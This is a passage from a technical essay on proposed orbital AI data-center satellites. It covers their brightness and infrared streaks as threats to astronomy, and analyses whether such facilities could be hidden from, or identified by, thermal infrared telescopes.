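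A swarm's visibility depends on the number of satellites as well as the brightness of each. In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) model three fleets from company filings. They treat every satellite as a sphere that scatters light evenly and reflects 20 percent of it. Each sphere has a cross-section of 800 square meters, the figure SpaceX reported to the FCC, and reflects about 220 kilowatts of sunlight, close to the heat an AI1 satellite would radiate from its processors. The table gives their counts for a winter evening at latitude 30 degrees, at 6 p.m. for the first two fleets and 7 p.m. for the third, with the satellites packed into narrow rings.

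| Objects in the sky | Satellites modeled | Brighter than magnitude 3 | Brighter than magnitude 5 and at least 10° up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's fleet | 1,198,120 | 66,000 | 79,000 |
| Blue Origin's Sunrise | 51,600 | 4,400 | 6,000 |
| Cowboy Space's Stampede | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Stars | — | 56 | 470 |

This model includes more than a million SpaceX satellites because the orbits in a table in the company's updated filing add up to more than its stated total. The satellites may, however, be larger than the model assumes. Boley and colleagues note that SpaceX has since mentioned areas of up to 1,500 square meters, and Cowboy Space has mentioned 3,870 square meters. They also calculate that a sun-synchronous satellite must fly above about 1,400 km to stay in sunlight all year. SpaceX's satellites would fly lower, so even those along the day-night line would pass through the Earth's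 shadow in some seasons. While in shadow, they would not be seen in visible light, but their radiators would stay warm.

Individual satellites are fainter in a more detailed model. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, simulated one year of observations at the Rubin Observatory, a wide-field survey telescope in Chile, with 998,240 satellites in orbit. Each satellite has a 400-kilowatt solar array angled 20 degrees away from the Sun, a scaled-up Starlink body, and a white radiator with 110 square meters on each face. Most of the satellites in the simulation are near magnitude 6, but they brighten to between magnitude 2 and 4 when their arrays reflect sunlight toward the telescope like a mirror.

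In *Rings in the Sky*, by contrast, about 60 percent of the SpaceX satellites above the horizon are brighter than magnitude 3, or at least 16 times as bright as magnitude 6. Much of the gap probably comes from the shape, because a sphere scatters light in every direction, whereas a flat array facing the Sun sends little toward the ground except in occasional glints. SpaceX has not published the reflectivity data needed to resolve the difference.

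The radiator in the Rubin simulation is also too small. To shed 400 kilowatts from 220 square meters of emitting surface at an emissivity of 0.9, it would have to run at about 435 K (162 °C), hotter than ordinary processors could tolerate. A satellite of that power would need a larger radiator, which would reflect more light.

Jangid and colleagues find that about 20 percent of Rubin's exposures over the year would contain at least one sunlit satellite, and more than 80 percent would on the worst nights. A typical twilight exposure would contain about 100 streaks. On an average night the streaks would ruin 5 to 10 percent of the pixels in twilight images, and in the worst exposure they would ruin 96 percent. Launching only a tenth of the fleet would reduce the average twilight loss to 2.3 percent. The loss falls more slowly than the number of satellites because one very bright streak can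 spoil much of an image.

The damage to such a camera also rises sharply once satellites pass a certain brightness. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, calculates the effect of a million data center satellites at three assumed brightnesses, well after the end of twilight. When the satellites are at magnitude 7, adjusted to a distance of 550 km, a 15-second Rubin exposure contains 12 to 31 trails and loses 1 to 3 percent of its area. At magnitude 6, the loss jumps to 39 percent overhead. Low in the sky, the damaged areas add up to more than the whole image because the trails overlap. The number of trails doesn't change, but brighter trails saturate the detector and create false copies of themselves elsewhere in the image.

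An ordinary camera on a large telescope has a smaller field of view and no such threshold. For a 300-second exposure with one of these cameras on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, Hainaut finds 4 to 12 satellite trails and a loss of 6 to 16 percent at magnitude 7. He recommends keeping the total number of satellites below about 100,000, even if they all meet the brightness guideline.

The two studies differ widely on how much the fleet would brighten the sky as a whole. Hainaut estimates that sunlight from magnitude 7 satellites, scattered by the atmosphere, would add 0.1 to 0.2 percent to a dark sky's natural brightness. Instruments that cannot detect the individual satellites would record a further 0.6 to 1.5 percent as diffuse light. The Rubin simulation gives an increase of more than 1,000 percent near twilight on moonless nights. Its satellites are brighter, and more of them are in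 sunlight at that hour. But Hainaut's figure for diffuse light stays below 10 percent even at magnitude 5, the brightest case in the calculation. The larger figure deserves caution until someone runs both models with the same satellites at the same time of night.

### The astronomers' objection about heat

All four studies deal with visible light. Boley and colleagues name the radiators as a concern for infrared astronomy but do not model them. The American Astronomical Society (2026) raised the same concern in its March filing on SpaceX's application. Operators can darken a satellite's surfaces or tilt its panels to reduce reflections, but the society argued that it is "physically impossible to make hot objects like satellites faint in thermal infrared wavelengths." In its reply to earlier criticism, SpaceX (2026) had offered to establish infrared guidelines, but the society dismissed the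 offer as vague.

In April the American Astronomical Society (2026) also objected that Starcloud's application for 88,000 satellites set no binding limit on the heat they would radiate. The society filed comments on Blue Origin's application in May (American Astronomical Society, 2026). In both filings, it warns that the satellites' combined infrared background could blind sensitive instruments.

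The society is right about individual satellites. From 1,000 km away, a satellite radiating 175 kilowatts at 300 K has a flux density of about 31,000 janskys at 10 microns. This is about 800 times as bright as Vega at that wavelength, where stars like Vega are faint. In visible light, a satellite of magnitude 6 is about 250 times fainter than Vega. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes that each satellite emits 100 kilowatts of infrared and calls this "a major headache for infrared astronomy."

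The warning about a general background is less convincing for telescopes on the ground. If the air emits a tenth as much as a blackbody at 280 K, a million 175-kilowatt satellites spread evenly around the Earth at 850 km would brighten the atmosphere's own glow at 10 microns by only about three parts in a million. Including the heat of the solar arrays would raise that to around 10 parts in a million.

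Streaks are the more serious threat, and in the infrared they would continue all night, because a working radiator keeps emitting heat in the Earth's shadow. In the simulation by Jangid and colleagues, satellites cross Rubin's field of view about 180,000 times on an average night, but they are in sunlight for only about 60,000 of those crossings. A thermal infrared camera with the same field and schedule would be exposed to all 180,000.

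Telescopes in low orbit also record these streaks, including faint ones that the atmosphere's glow would hide from a telescope on the ground. SPHEREx, a NASA telescope that maps the whole sky in the near infrared, orbits at 650 km, below all the orbits in the Rubin simulation. Using the known distribution of satellite orbits, *The SPHEREx Sky Simulator* (2025) predicts one or two streaks in a typical image, which the mission's software will flag. SPHEREx observes only at wavelengths up to 5 microns, where a radiator at 340 K emits about 3 percent of its power. A telescope observing at 10 microns from the same altitude would record much brighter streaks.

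## The argument that nothing warm can hide in space

Telescopes can detect warm objects from so far away that many writers have concluded that nothing in space can hide. Wargame designers and science-fiction authors worked out the argument for warships and gave it a slogan, "There ain't no stealth in space." It has four premises:

1. A working machine must emit its heat.
2. The sky behind it is cold.
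3. Observers can search the whole sky quickly.
4. Observers who have seen a warm object once can follow it.

A data center is in some respects harder to hide than a warship, because it gives off heat year-round and its operator cannot reduce the heat without reducing the computing. But the argument's premises do not rule out hiding it from an observer whose direction the operator knows.

### Where the argument came from

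The argument spread through mailing lists and Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Barclay (2000), in *Detection by IR*, asked fellow wargamers how far away an infrared sensor could detect a ship's drive. Another player, Brian Quirt, replied that he had read in the Usenet group rec.arts.sf.science that the infrared telescopes of the day could detect the Space Shuttle's maneuvering thrusters firing in the asteroid belt, and its main engines well beyond Pluto. He added that he lacked the training to check the mathematics.

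Winchell Chung also posted in that discussion, under his pen name Nyrath. His website, Atomic Rockets, is a reference for writers and game designers on realistic spacecraft, and it became the usual place to send anyone who proposed a stealthy spaceship. *Winchell Chung's Atomic Rockets* (2021) traces the site's inspiration to writers including Arthur C. Clarke, Robert Heinlein and Jerry Pournelle.

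The game designer Ken Burnside wrote the best-known essay making this argument, "The Hot Equations", which Author Wars' *The Hot Equations* dates to 2014. The essay was a finalist the following year for a Hugo, one of science fiction's main awards. Will's Commonplace Book's *About The Hot Equations* (2015) quotes its main points to dispute them. Burnside argued that space has almost no horizon to hide behind, and that a drive's flare reveals the mass of the ship it pushes. A ship that shuts down its engines still has a warm power plant, and observers already know where to look for it.

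These arguments did not end the debate. Nicoll (2021) jokes in *Five Strategies for Sneaking Stealthy Space Hijinks Into SF* that any online thread explaining why stealth in space is impossible soon fills with schemes for achieving it.

### The Shuttle's engines

The claim about the Shuttle changed as people repeated it. By 2015 a commenter on Will's Commonplace Book was saying that the maneuvering engines were visible from Mars and the main engines from Neptune and Pluto. These retellings omit the original calculation, but it is easy to redo.

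Each of the Shuttle's two maneuvering engines pushed with about 26.7 kilonewtons and expelled gas at about 3.1 km per second, so the two jets together carried about 83 megawatts. Nearly all of that power was the gas's kinetic energy, and only a small part left as infrared light. Even if the jets had radiated all 83 megawatts at the right wavelengths, the Maui telescope in Hafemeister's reactor study could have detected them in one second from no farther than about 11.5 million km. The nearest part of the asteroid belt is about 1.1 AU away, 14 times as far.

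Atomic Rockets assumes a better telescope. Oestreich (2021) quotes the site's formula for the range at which current technology could detect a ship with its drive off:

R = 13.4 √A T²

Here R is in kilometers, A is the ship's area in square meters and T is its temperature in kelvin. If A is the area facing the observer, the formula implies that the telescope can detect as little as about 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square meter, or 1/500 of the Maui limit. At that threshold, it could detect the maneuvering engines from 1.7 AU if the jets radiate all their power and from 0.17 AU if they radiate 1 percent. The main engines' jets carried about 15 GW, so it could detect them from 23 AU if they radiate all of it, which is less than Pluto's minimum distance from the Sun of about 30 AU.

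A telescope would have to register about 10⁻¹⁸ watts per square meter to see the small engines in the middle of the asteroid belt at the more realistic 1 percent. The James Webb Space Telescope should manage that in a minute or two if it is already pointed at the right spot. The claim was therefore probably wrong about the telescopes of 2000, and it is right about today's only if the observer knows when and where to look. Timing matters because the burns were short. According to NASA, the first, which took the Shuttle to orbital speed, lasted about 105 seconds, and the second, which made the orbit circular, lasted 95 seconds.

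### Heat against a cold sky

The premise that a machine must emit its heat is close to a law of physics, though its operator can partly choose when and in which direction the heat leaves. The poster who opened the Usenet thread *James S.A. Corey's answer to There Aint No Stealth In Space* (2016) suggested that better power plants could reduce the waste heat. Atomic Rockets had assumed a reactor that turned 20 percent of its heat into electricity, while some fusion designs are projected to reach up to 90 percent.

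That improvement would help a data center less than a ship. If a data center uses 1 GW of electricity, it and its power plant give off 5 GW of heat in total when the plant is 20 percent efficient, and 1.1 GW when the plant is 90 percent efficient. That reduction cuts the detection range by about half. Nearly all the remaining heat comes from the computing itself, so no improvement in the power plant can remove it.

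The premise that the sky is cold also holds well. NASA's *Spacecraft Thermal Engineering Course* (2022) gives the temperature of space as about 4 K. At 10 microns the sky is brighter than a 4 K background would be, because sunlight warms the dust between the planets. Seen from above the atmosphere, this dust glows at roughly half a millijansky per square arcsecond, about a millionth of the glow that a telescope on the ground looks through. A 1 GW facility at 1 AU, with a flux density of 8 millijanskys, is about 16 times as bright as a square arcsecond of the dust.

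### Searching the sky and following what turns up

Defenders of the argument often say that one camera could search the whole sky in four hours. The Korean blog post *우주에서 스텔스는 가능한가* ("Is Stealth Possible in Space?"), by ellipsoid, reproduces the Atomic Rockets passage that this figure comes from. Each exposure from a wide-angle camera covers about 100 square degrees, so 480 overlapping exposures cover the sky's 41,000 square degrees. At 30 seconds each, the exposures take four hours.

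The exposure time is for an object of magnitude 12, about the passage's estimate for a ship's drive. Finding a radiator by its heat requires an infrared camera, and few of those have such a wide view. According to the passage, the camera would also have trouble within about 2 degrees of the Sun, and it would record only the brightness and temperature of a point moving against the stars, without positively identifying it.

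ellipsoid objects that no telescope can sweep the sky so fast. Real surveys are slower, but not hopelessly so. ATLAS, a set of telescopes that searches for asteroids on course for the Earth, became the first survey to cover the entire dark sky every 24 hours, according to SciTechDaily's *NASA State-of-the-Art Asteroid Tracking System Now Capable of Full Sky Search* (2022). It works in reflected sunlight and looks for objects far fainter than magnitude 12.

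Search speed matters mainly for brief events. Mikkel Haaheim, the main critic in the Usenet thread, pointed out that a four-hour sweep has only a 1 in 12 chance of catching a ship that releases its heat in a 20-minute burn. For a 105-second Shuttle burn, the chance is below 1 percent. A data center has to run for months or years to be worth building, so even a slow survey will scan it many times. A poster in the forum thread *Stealth space* calls Atomic Rockets far too optimistic about detection, but accepts that observers can find asteroids throughout the solar system given several months.

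Tracking an object requires knowing its distance as well as its direction. FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* explains that an infrared telescope cannot measure distance directly because, unlike a radar, it sends out no pulse to time. Two telescopes far apart can find the distance by triangulation. In the Usenet thread, a poster called eripe proposed putting telescopes at the Earth-Sun Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can keep its place relative to both bodies with little fuel.

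Haaheim replied that two telescopes would rarely catch the same burn at the same moment. He also argued that a ship moving at 10 km per second could be 4,000 pixels away by the next four-hour sweep, but he wrongly calculated that each pixel covers 35 km at a distance of 1 AU. A 350-megapixel image of 100 square degrees has pixels about 1,400 km wide at that distance, so the ship would move only about 100 pixels. Pixels that coarse do support his argument that the camera could not measure the size or direction of an exhaust plume.

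Neither difficulty is serious for a data center. It emits heat continuously, so two telescopes can observe it on the same night or on different nights. When it is not using its engines, gravity determines its path, so astronomers can calculate its orbit from a modest number of sightings.

### The published case that stealth is possible

The blog ToughSF made the most detailed case against the slogan. Its *Stealth in Space is Possible IV* (2016) treats detection as a matter of degree. In a "soft" detection, a wide-angle sensor picks up something warmer than empty space in a certain direction but does not measure its position or speed. A "hard" detection gives its position, but observers must still identify the ship and then track it closely enough to fire. The aim of stealth is to delay each of these steps.

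The series uses a spaceship with a 1 GW drive as its example. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible* (2016) calculates that the ship gives off 300 megawatts of heat at full power and that a sensor able to detect 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square meter could see it from 32.5 AU. The inverse-square law gives about 10 AU for that sensor. Detecting the ship from 32.5 AU would take a sensor ten times as sensitive, so the mistake overstates how easy the ship is to detect.

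Other errors make hiding look easier. ToughSF's *Stealth in Space is Possible III* (2016) describes a ship that cuts its radiators' heat output to 28 kilowatts by cooling all 294 square meters of them to 208 K, and says this makes the ship undetectable beyond 10,000 km. For the same area and temperature, the Atomic Rockets formula gives a detection range of about 10 million km, a thousand times as far.

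The quiet ship still has 15 newtons of thrust. Part IV of the series says it could move up to 6.5 million km in a day, leaving observers an enormous volume to search after a soft detection. Only a ship weighing less than 9 kilograms could move that far with that thrust. A 1 GW data center built at the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX claims for AI1 would weigh about 14,000 tons and would move only about 4 km in a day.

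The physics behind the quiet ship is sound, since a machine that gives off less heat is harder to see. A ship can coast for months on 28 kilowatts, but a 1 GW data center that cut its heat to that level would have to cut its computing by a factor of more than 30,000, unless it had somewhere else to put the heat.

ToughSF accepts that observers will eventually detect its ships, but argues that a fleet on an eight-month voyage gains a great deal if the enemy sees it only in the last week. Up-Ship (2020) similarly concludes that hiding a ship with a working reactor is possible but hard, limited and often temporary. Temporary concealment is more useful to an attacker than to the operator of a data center, who would gain only enough time to finish a particular job.

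### Sending the heat in one direction

A radiator that sent its heat away from every telescope would be very hard to detect. Thermodynamics allows such a radiator but sets a minimum size for the opening through which the heat leaves.

A blackbody is a perfect diffuse emitter (NASA 2023), so its surface looks equally bright from every angle. That brightness, or radiance, is σT⁴/π watts per square meter per unit of solid angle. Mirrors and lenses can redirect the light, but they cannot raise its radiance. If they could, a radiator's light could be focused to heat an object above the radiator's own temperature. Heat would then flow unaided from cold to hot, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

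Suppose, then, that a flat opening of area A sends all its light into a cone of half-angle θ. In each direction inside the cone, its radiance is at most σT⁴/π. At an angle φ from the axis the opening looks smaller by a factor of cos φ, and the ring of sky at that angle has a solid angle of 2π sin φ dφ. Adding up the rings from the axis to the edge of the cone gives the most power the opening can emit:

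P = A (σT⁴/π) ∫₀^θ 2π sin φ cos φ dφ = AσT⁴ sin²θ

The opening therefore needs an area of at least

A = P / (σT⁴ sin²θ)

When θ is 90 degrees, this is the ordinary radiation law for a one-sided panel. Narrower cones need much larger openings. The table gives the minimum opening for 1 GW at 300 K. It also gives the detection range for an observer inside the cone, relative to the range for a source that radiates equally in all directions.

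| Half-angle of cone | Share of the sky | Minimum opening for 1 GW at 300 K | Range inside the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 2.2 km² | 1.4 times as far |
| 30° | 6.7% | 8.7 km² | 3.9 times as far |
| 10° | 0.76% | 72 km² | 11 times as far |
| 1° | 0.0076% | 7,100 km² | 115 times as far |

A 10-degree cone therefore needs an opening of about 72 square kilometers, more than four times the area of the solar array in Lumen Orbit's 5 GW design. If the opening faced the Sun at the Earth's distance, it would take in 98 GW of sunlight, nearly a hundred times the heat it was meant to hide. The structure around the opening would also have to stay cold, although its mirrors would absorb a little of the heat they redirected.

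A laser does not get around the limit. Waste heat carries entropy and laser light carries almost none, so a machine that turned some of its waste heat into a laser beam would still have to shed the rest as ordinary heat at a lower temperature.

A forum poster called tater argued against directed radiators in *Necro about stealth in space split from some unknown thread*. Tater said that beaming heat so narrowly would require imaginary technology, and that sending it toward a large part of the sky helps only if there are no sensors there. The formula supports the first objection for very narrow beams, but a 30-degree cone is not absurd for an operator who can already build square kilometers of radiator.

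The second objection depends on how many observers there are and where. Four telescopes at the corners of a triangular pyramid, with the facility inside, are enough to put at least one in the path of any one-sided radiator. Guaranteeing a telescope inside every possible 10-degree cone takes at least 132, because each telescope covers only 0.76 percent of directions. But the operator would have to know where all the telescopes were and keep the beam away from them as everything orbited the Sun. ToughSF says that directed radiators work when the enemy's sensors are concentrated in one part of the sky, and that observers could hide their sensors too.

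### Storing the heat

In the novels discussed in the Usenet thread, stealthy warships keep their heat inside the hull until they fight. Ice is a good heat sink, since melting a kilogram absorbs 334 kilojoules. A 1 GW facility produces 8.64 × 10¹³ joules of heat in a day, enough to melt about 260,000 tonnes of ice. That much ice would form a cube about 66 meters on a side and weigh about 18 times as much as a facility built at AI1's ratio of power to mass. Starting with very cold ice and letting the meltwater warm to 27 °C would roughly halve the amount needed.

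The facility would then have to refreeze the water by radiating the whole day's heat. If it did so in one hour each day, it would be at least 24 times as bright during that hour as a facility that radiated steadily, and visible from about five times as far. If the operator did not know the survey's schedule, a four-hour sweep would have a 1 in 4 chance of catching the release on any given day, and about a 94 percent chance of catching at least one in ten days.

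Throwing the coolant away avoids this problem. ToughSF's *The Hydrogen Steamer Stealth Spaceship* (2016) proposes a ship that boils liquid hydrogen to stay cold. Boiling a kilogram of hydrogen and warming the gas to 300 K absorbs about 4 megajoules, so a 1 GW facility would use about 22,000 tonnes a day, more than the facility's own mass. The method suits a ship that needs little power for a limited time. ToughSF's *Permanent and Perfect Stealth in Space* (2018) acknowledges that even this ship was vulnerable to radar and could hardly maneuver.

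An asteroid could supply a much larger mass to absorb the heat, but it would eventually warm up as well.

### Cold shields, the Sun's glare and planets

A shield between the radiator and the observer blocks the view, but it cannot make the heat disappear. If the shield encloses the whole facility, it warms until it emits heat as fast as the facility produces it. A larger shield is cooler and emits at longer wavelengths, where other telescopes can look. If the shield covers only one side, the heat leaves on the other, and the facility becomes a form of directed radiator.

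Sunlight warms the shield as well. A flat black sheet that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance and radiates from both faces settles at about 331 K, as warm as a data center's radiators. A reflective sheet stays cooler, but another observer may see the sunlight it reflects.

The United States seems to have tried a reflective shield. A commenter in *Applying Nicoll's Law* (2013) describes Misty, a class of spy satellite that reportedly deployed a reflective balloon, angled so that observers below saw only a reflection of dark sky. Ted Molczan, a Canadian hobbyist, and his fellow observers spotted a satellite they believed was a Misty. Molczan later believed that its controllers had then programmed it to hide from the places where skilled observers lived, though people in other cities could still see it. Most of the subject remains classified, as FAS's *The Stealth Satellite Mystery* notes,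 so this account depends on inference and press reports. It is at least consistent with the geometry, because a flat reflector can hide a satellite from only some places at a time.

More recently, Qiang Li's team at Zhejiang University in China has developed infrared camouflage that could hide satellites from sensors on the ground, according to The Debrief's *Stealth Satellites?*. In principle, a surface could avoid emitting between 8 and 13 microns, where the air is transparent, and emit at wavelengths that the air absorbs. A 300 K radiator that emitted nothing in that band would need about 47 percent more area to shed the same heat. A telescope in orbit could still see it at the other wavelengths.

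The Sun's glare hides even objects that have no shield. GTOM's *How far could we detect a rocket in space?* cites the Chelyabinsk meteor, which exploded over Russia in 2013 after approaching from the Sun's direction, as a reason to doubt the detection ranges on Atomic Rockets. Infrared telescopes usually point well away from the Sun to keep their instruments cold, so the region they cannot search is much wider than the 2 degrees in the four-hour calculation. An object orbiting at Venus's distance is never more than about 47 degrees from the Sun as seen from the Earth, but it can be opposite the Sun in the sky for a telescope orbiting closer to the Sun than the object.

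Planets offer less cover. Burnside wrote that the Earth can hide a ship in low orbit for at most 15 minutes at a time. Will's Commonplace Book replied that an observer as far away as Mars would lose sight of it for nearly half of each orbit. For a satellite at 550 km, the actual figure is about 37 percent, or 36 minutes. A ship could fire its engines unseen during that time, but a data center's radiators would still be warm each time it reappeared.

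The Earth's own heat is a bigger obstacle for an observer so far away, since the planet emits about 100 million times as much infrared as a 1 GW facility. The far side of the Moon would permanently hide an installation from the Earth, but not from a telescope orbiting the Moon.

### Decoys and crowds

Haaheim thought the participants in the debate were confusing detecting a ship with noticing it. He argued that radar can pick up a stealth aircraft, but the echo is so weak that operators may dismiss it as a bird. A warship could likewise escape notice by looking ordinary in a solar system full of reactors and freighters. eripe answered that legal ships would carry transponders, so any warm point without one would attract attention. ToughSF agrees that a warship could not easily pass as a civilian vessel, because it would also need a believable record of where it had been.

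An operator could also deploy decoys. Burnside argued that a decoy must match the real ship's drive flare, motion and mass, so it would cost nearly as much as a ship. Will's Commonplace Book countered that a device that only makes heat and light is simpler than a rocket engine and weighs less. One reader replied that the decoy would still need as much energy as the ship it imitated. Another replied that an object unable to maneuver would soon be recognized as a decoy.

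These replies are weaker when the decoy imitates a data center, because data centers seldom maneuver. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, the decoy does not need a power plant either. A black sheet of about 0.73 square kilometers, facing the Sun, absorbs 1 GW of sunlight and re-emits it at 331 K. A telescope that measured only total heat and temperature could not distinguish the sheet from a 1 GW data center.

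Burnside's condition about mass still applies, because sunlight pushes on whatever absorbs it. If the decoy sheet weighed 10 grams per square meter, sunlight would push it about 1,700 km off the path it would follow under gravity alone in a day. A 14,000-ton facility with 2.5 square kilometers of solar array would drift only about 3 km. To move like the real facility, the decoy would have to weigh thousands of tons.

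## Telling a computer from other warm objects

A dark sheet in sunlight can emit as much heat as a solar-powered data center because energy is conserved. Solar cells turn some of the sunlight they absorb into electricity, which becomes heat in the processors, so a solar-powered computer emits no more heat in total than any dark object that absorbs the same sunlight. A 1 GW facility whose arrays convert a quarter of the sunlight falling on them needs about 2.9 square kilometers of array and emits about 3.6 GW of heat, as does a painted sheet of the same size and darkness.

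Only a facility with its own energy source, such as a reactor, emits more than it absorbs. An observer can test for this by comparing an object's infrared output with the most sunlight that could fall on it. A plain black surface at the Earth's distance from the Sun can reach only 394 K, even with its back insulated, so a reactor with radiators at 800 K is easy to identify. For weaker sources, like the small reactors that Hafemeister found hard to separate from ordinary satellites, the observer needs a good estimate of the object's area. The test is easier far from the Sun. At Jupiter's distance, a black sheet facing the Sun settles near 145 K, so an object at 300 K there must have a power source or a large mirror.

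### A panel with and without a load

Take one square meter of thin panel facing the Sun at the Earth's distance, and ignore any heat from the Earth. The panel absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight, or 1,225 watts, and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.85. When nothing draws electricity from it, its temperature satisfies

2 × 0.85 × σT⁴ = 1,225

which gives 336 K. Suppose that processors now draw off a quarter of the incoming sunlight, 340 watts, as electricity. The panel has only 885 watts left to radiate, so it cools to about 310 K. The other 340 watts reappear at the radiator, which needs about a quarter of a square meter of two-sided panel to shed them at 340 K.

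The table compares this panel with other sources. The last row is for the same 340 watts of electricity from a reactor that is 20 percent efficient.

| Source | Solar panel temperature | Heat from solar panel | Heat from other surfaces | Total infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted sheet, or computer switched off | 336 K | 1,225 W | 0 | 1,225 W |
| Computer at work, or an electric heater | 310 K | 885 W | 340 W | 1,225 W |
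| Solar power satellite that beams away 70% of its electricity | 310 K | 885 W | 102 W | 987 W |
| Computer with a reactor | No panel | 0 | 1,700 W | 1,700 W |

An observer can calculate the maximum amount of computing from the total heat emitted. An object that emits 3.6 GW of reradiated sunlight could produce at most about 1.2 GW of electricity with cells that convert 30 percent of the light, but it might produce none. The panel's temperature narrows this range only if the observer already knows properties such as the panel's tilt and how much sunlight it absorbs. An idle panel also settles at 310 K if it is tilted 44 degrees away from the Sun, or if its surface absorbs 65 percent of sunlight instead of 90 percent.

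A change in temperature is more informative than a single reading. If a solar panel that has not turned cools by 26 K while another part of the same object warms up, something has begun to draw power. An observer cannot tell from the heat whether it is a processor, because an electric heater of the same wattage would warm a radiator equally.

### Reading temperatures from a point of light

Most satellites are too small or too far away for a thermal camera to show their parts. At 10 microns, a telescope in low orbit with a Hubble-sized 2.4-meter mirror could not separate points less than about 180 meters apart on a satellite in GEO. Observers therefore measure the satellite's total brightness in several bands. For a blackbody, the ratio of brightness in two bands depends only on temperature, not on size or distance. When the panel in the example cools from 336 to 310 K, its brightness at 8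 microns relative to 12 microns falls by about 13 percent. Observers can then use the temperature, distance, and brightness to calculate the emitting area multiplied by its emissivity.

The choice of bands matters because satellites also reflect sunlight. *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects* (Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues, 2025) compares reflected sunlight with the glow of a 300 K blackbody. The reflected light can be 27 times as strong at 3.4 microns and about equal at 4.6 microns, but only 0.5% as strong at 12 microns.

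A data center's radiator should stand out more than most satellite radiators. *Infrared Sensing for Space-Based Space Domain Awareness*, a 2023 paper by Wright, Gordon and colleagues from the aerospace company Ball, gives a typical range of 100 to 350 watts per square meter for satellite radiators. AI1's radiators would shed about 680 watts per square meter of surface at the 150-kilowatt power first announced. Per unit area, a radiator at 340 K is about 50 percent brighter at 10 microns than a solar array at 310 K. A large telescope on the ground could even separate the two on a satellite in low orbit. In steady air, a 3.6-meter mirror can distinguish details of about 3.4 meters at that wavelength from 1,000 km away.

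### Heat in the Earth's shadow

An eclipse removes the sunlight and leaves only stored energy. A thin solar array cools below 250 K within about ten minutes, while processors running on batteries keep their radiator near its working temperature. In the example, with the array and radiator seen face-on, the radiator supplies a little over a quarter of the 10-micron light when both are in sunlight, and more than 80 percent after the array has cooled to 200 K.

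Warmth during an eclipse is therefore good evidence of a working power system, if the observer can rule out a massive passive object. Catsamas and colleagues note that a natural rock more than a meter in radius holds so much heat that its temperature barely changes in the shadow. Warmth is much weaker evidence of a computer, because television satellites also broadcast through eclipses on batteries, and almost every satellite has heaters. An operator can also avoid eclipses, and so this test, for most of the year by using an orbit along the day-night line.

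### What telescopes have measured

The best direct check so far comes from Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, who presented *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging* in 2025 at AMOS, a conference on tracking satellites. They searched the archive of WISE, a NASA telescope launched in 2009 to map the sky in four infrared bands, for satellites that had happened to cross its images. They matched more than 300 geosynchronous satellites and rocket bodies to known objects. For one communications satellite, they also obtained the operator's temperature records.

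WISE observed this satellite while its Earth-facing side was in shadow, just after a heater had come on to protect the electronics. The temperature the group calculated from WISE's four bands matched the onboard sensor's reading within the margin of error. They concluded that an outsider could have told that the satellite still had power.

This result shows that a telescope can measure a satellite's temperature from tens of thousands of kilometers away, but it is only one reading of one satellite. To protect the operator's data, the group published the temperatures only on a scale from 0 to 1, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the error in degrees. The group could also use the operator's records to identify which component was warm and why, but someone observing an unfamiliar satellite would not have those records.

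Catsamas and colleagues review other measurements, which give mixed results. Observers using a 3.6-meter telescope on Maui found that ten geosynchronous satellites had temperatures of roughly 320 to 490 K, and attributed the highest to hot transmitters facing the Earth. The same telescope recorded one satellite in service and again after it was retired, when it had cooled to between 260 and 320 K. But the retired satellite was probably tumbling, so part of the cooling may have occurred because its panels no longer faced the Sun steadily, not because it had lost power.

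Sorting satellites into types by their heat has worked only for coarse differences. The colors WISE measures can separate satellites with wings of solar panels from drum-shaped ones, but not two models of similar shape. Measurements from the Midcourse Space Experiment, an American surveillance satellite, showed that objects were cooler on average in eclipse than in sunlight, but their temperatures did not distinguish working spacecraft from spent rocket bodies.

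The closest case to detecting a working computer by its heat dates from 2006. NASA had lost contact with its IMAGE satellite, and observers on Maui tried to tell from its heat whether it was fully operating or in standby. Demars, Packard and colleagues report in *High-Fidelity Simulation of Dynamic Thermal Satellite Signatures with MuSES* that the expected temperature difference was too small for the observers to decide. The observers failed even though they knew exactly which satellite it was and who had built it. Their failure is mostly relevant to small satellites, because a data center's power use would change far more than IMAGE's did.

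### What simulations predict

Computer models suggest that better instruments could do more. Catsamas and colleagues modeled a geosynchronous satellite with a round body one meter in radius and about three square meters of solar panel. With no power flowing, the panels settle at 324 K and the body at 234 K. When 1,000 watts flow from the panels to the body, the panels cool to about 294 K and the body warms to about 270 K, so the gap shrinks from 90 K to 24 K.

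An observer who fits a single temperature to the whole satellite can miss this, because from some directions the warming of the body cancels the cooling of the panels and the average stays the same to within a few kelvin. The temperature gap between the body and the panels doesn't depend on the viewing direction. In the simulation, four bands with a signal 1,000 times the noise are enough to measure a 30 K gap to within about 3.5 K and to detect a change of 5 to 10 percent in the power flowing. When the gap falls below about 20 K, the error approaches the size of the gap.

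For an ordinary satellite, this makes the measurement hardest at full load, when the panels and body are closest in temperature. In a data center whose radiator becomes hotter than its panels as the load rises, the gap would close and then widen again, reaching 30 K in the example above.

The simulated observers' data contain random noise but no calibration errors. In WISE's real data at 12 and 22 microns, Caddy and colleagues found that calibration errors were too large for them to separate two temperatures, so they fitted only one. They estimate that a purpose-built telescope of WISE's size, with eight narrow bands, would need about five minutes to detect the 10-degree differences caused by shifting power and ten seconds to detect the 100-degree differences caused by a firing thruster.

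Wright and colleagues calculate a much stronger signal. In their model, adding a 1-kilowatt internal heat source to an object one meter across warms it by about 50 K and makes it nearly four times as bright between 5 and 6.4 microns. The kilowatt is in addition to the sunlight the object absorbs, so the result applies to an object powered by a reactor or a discharging battery. On a solar-powered satellite, the kilowatt would come from sunlight the panels already absorb, so the panels would cool as the electronics warmed.

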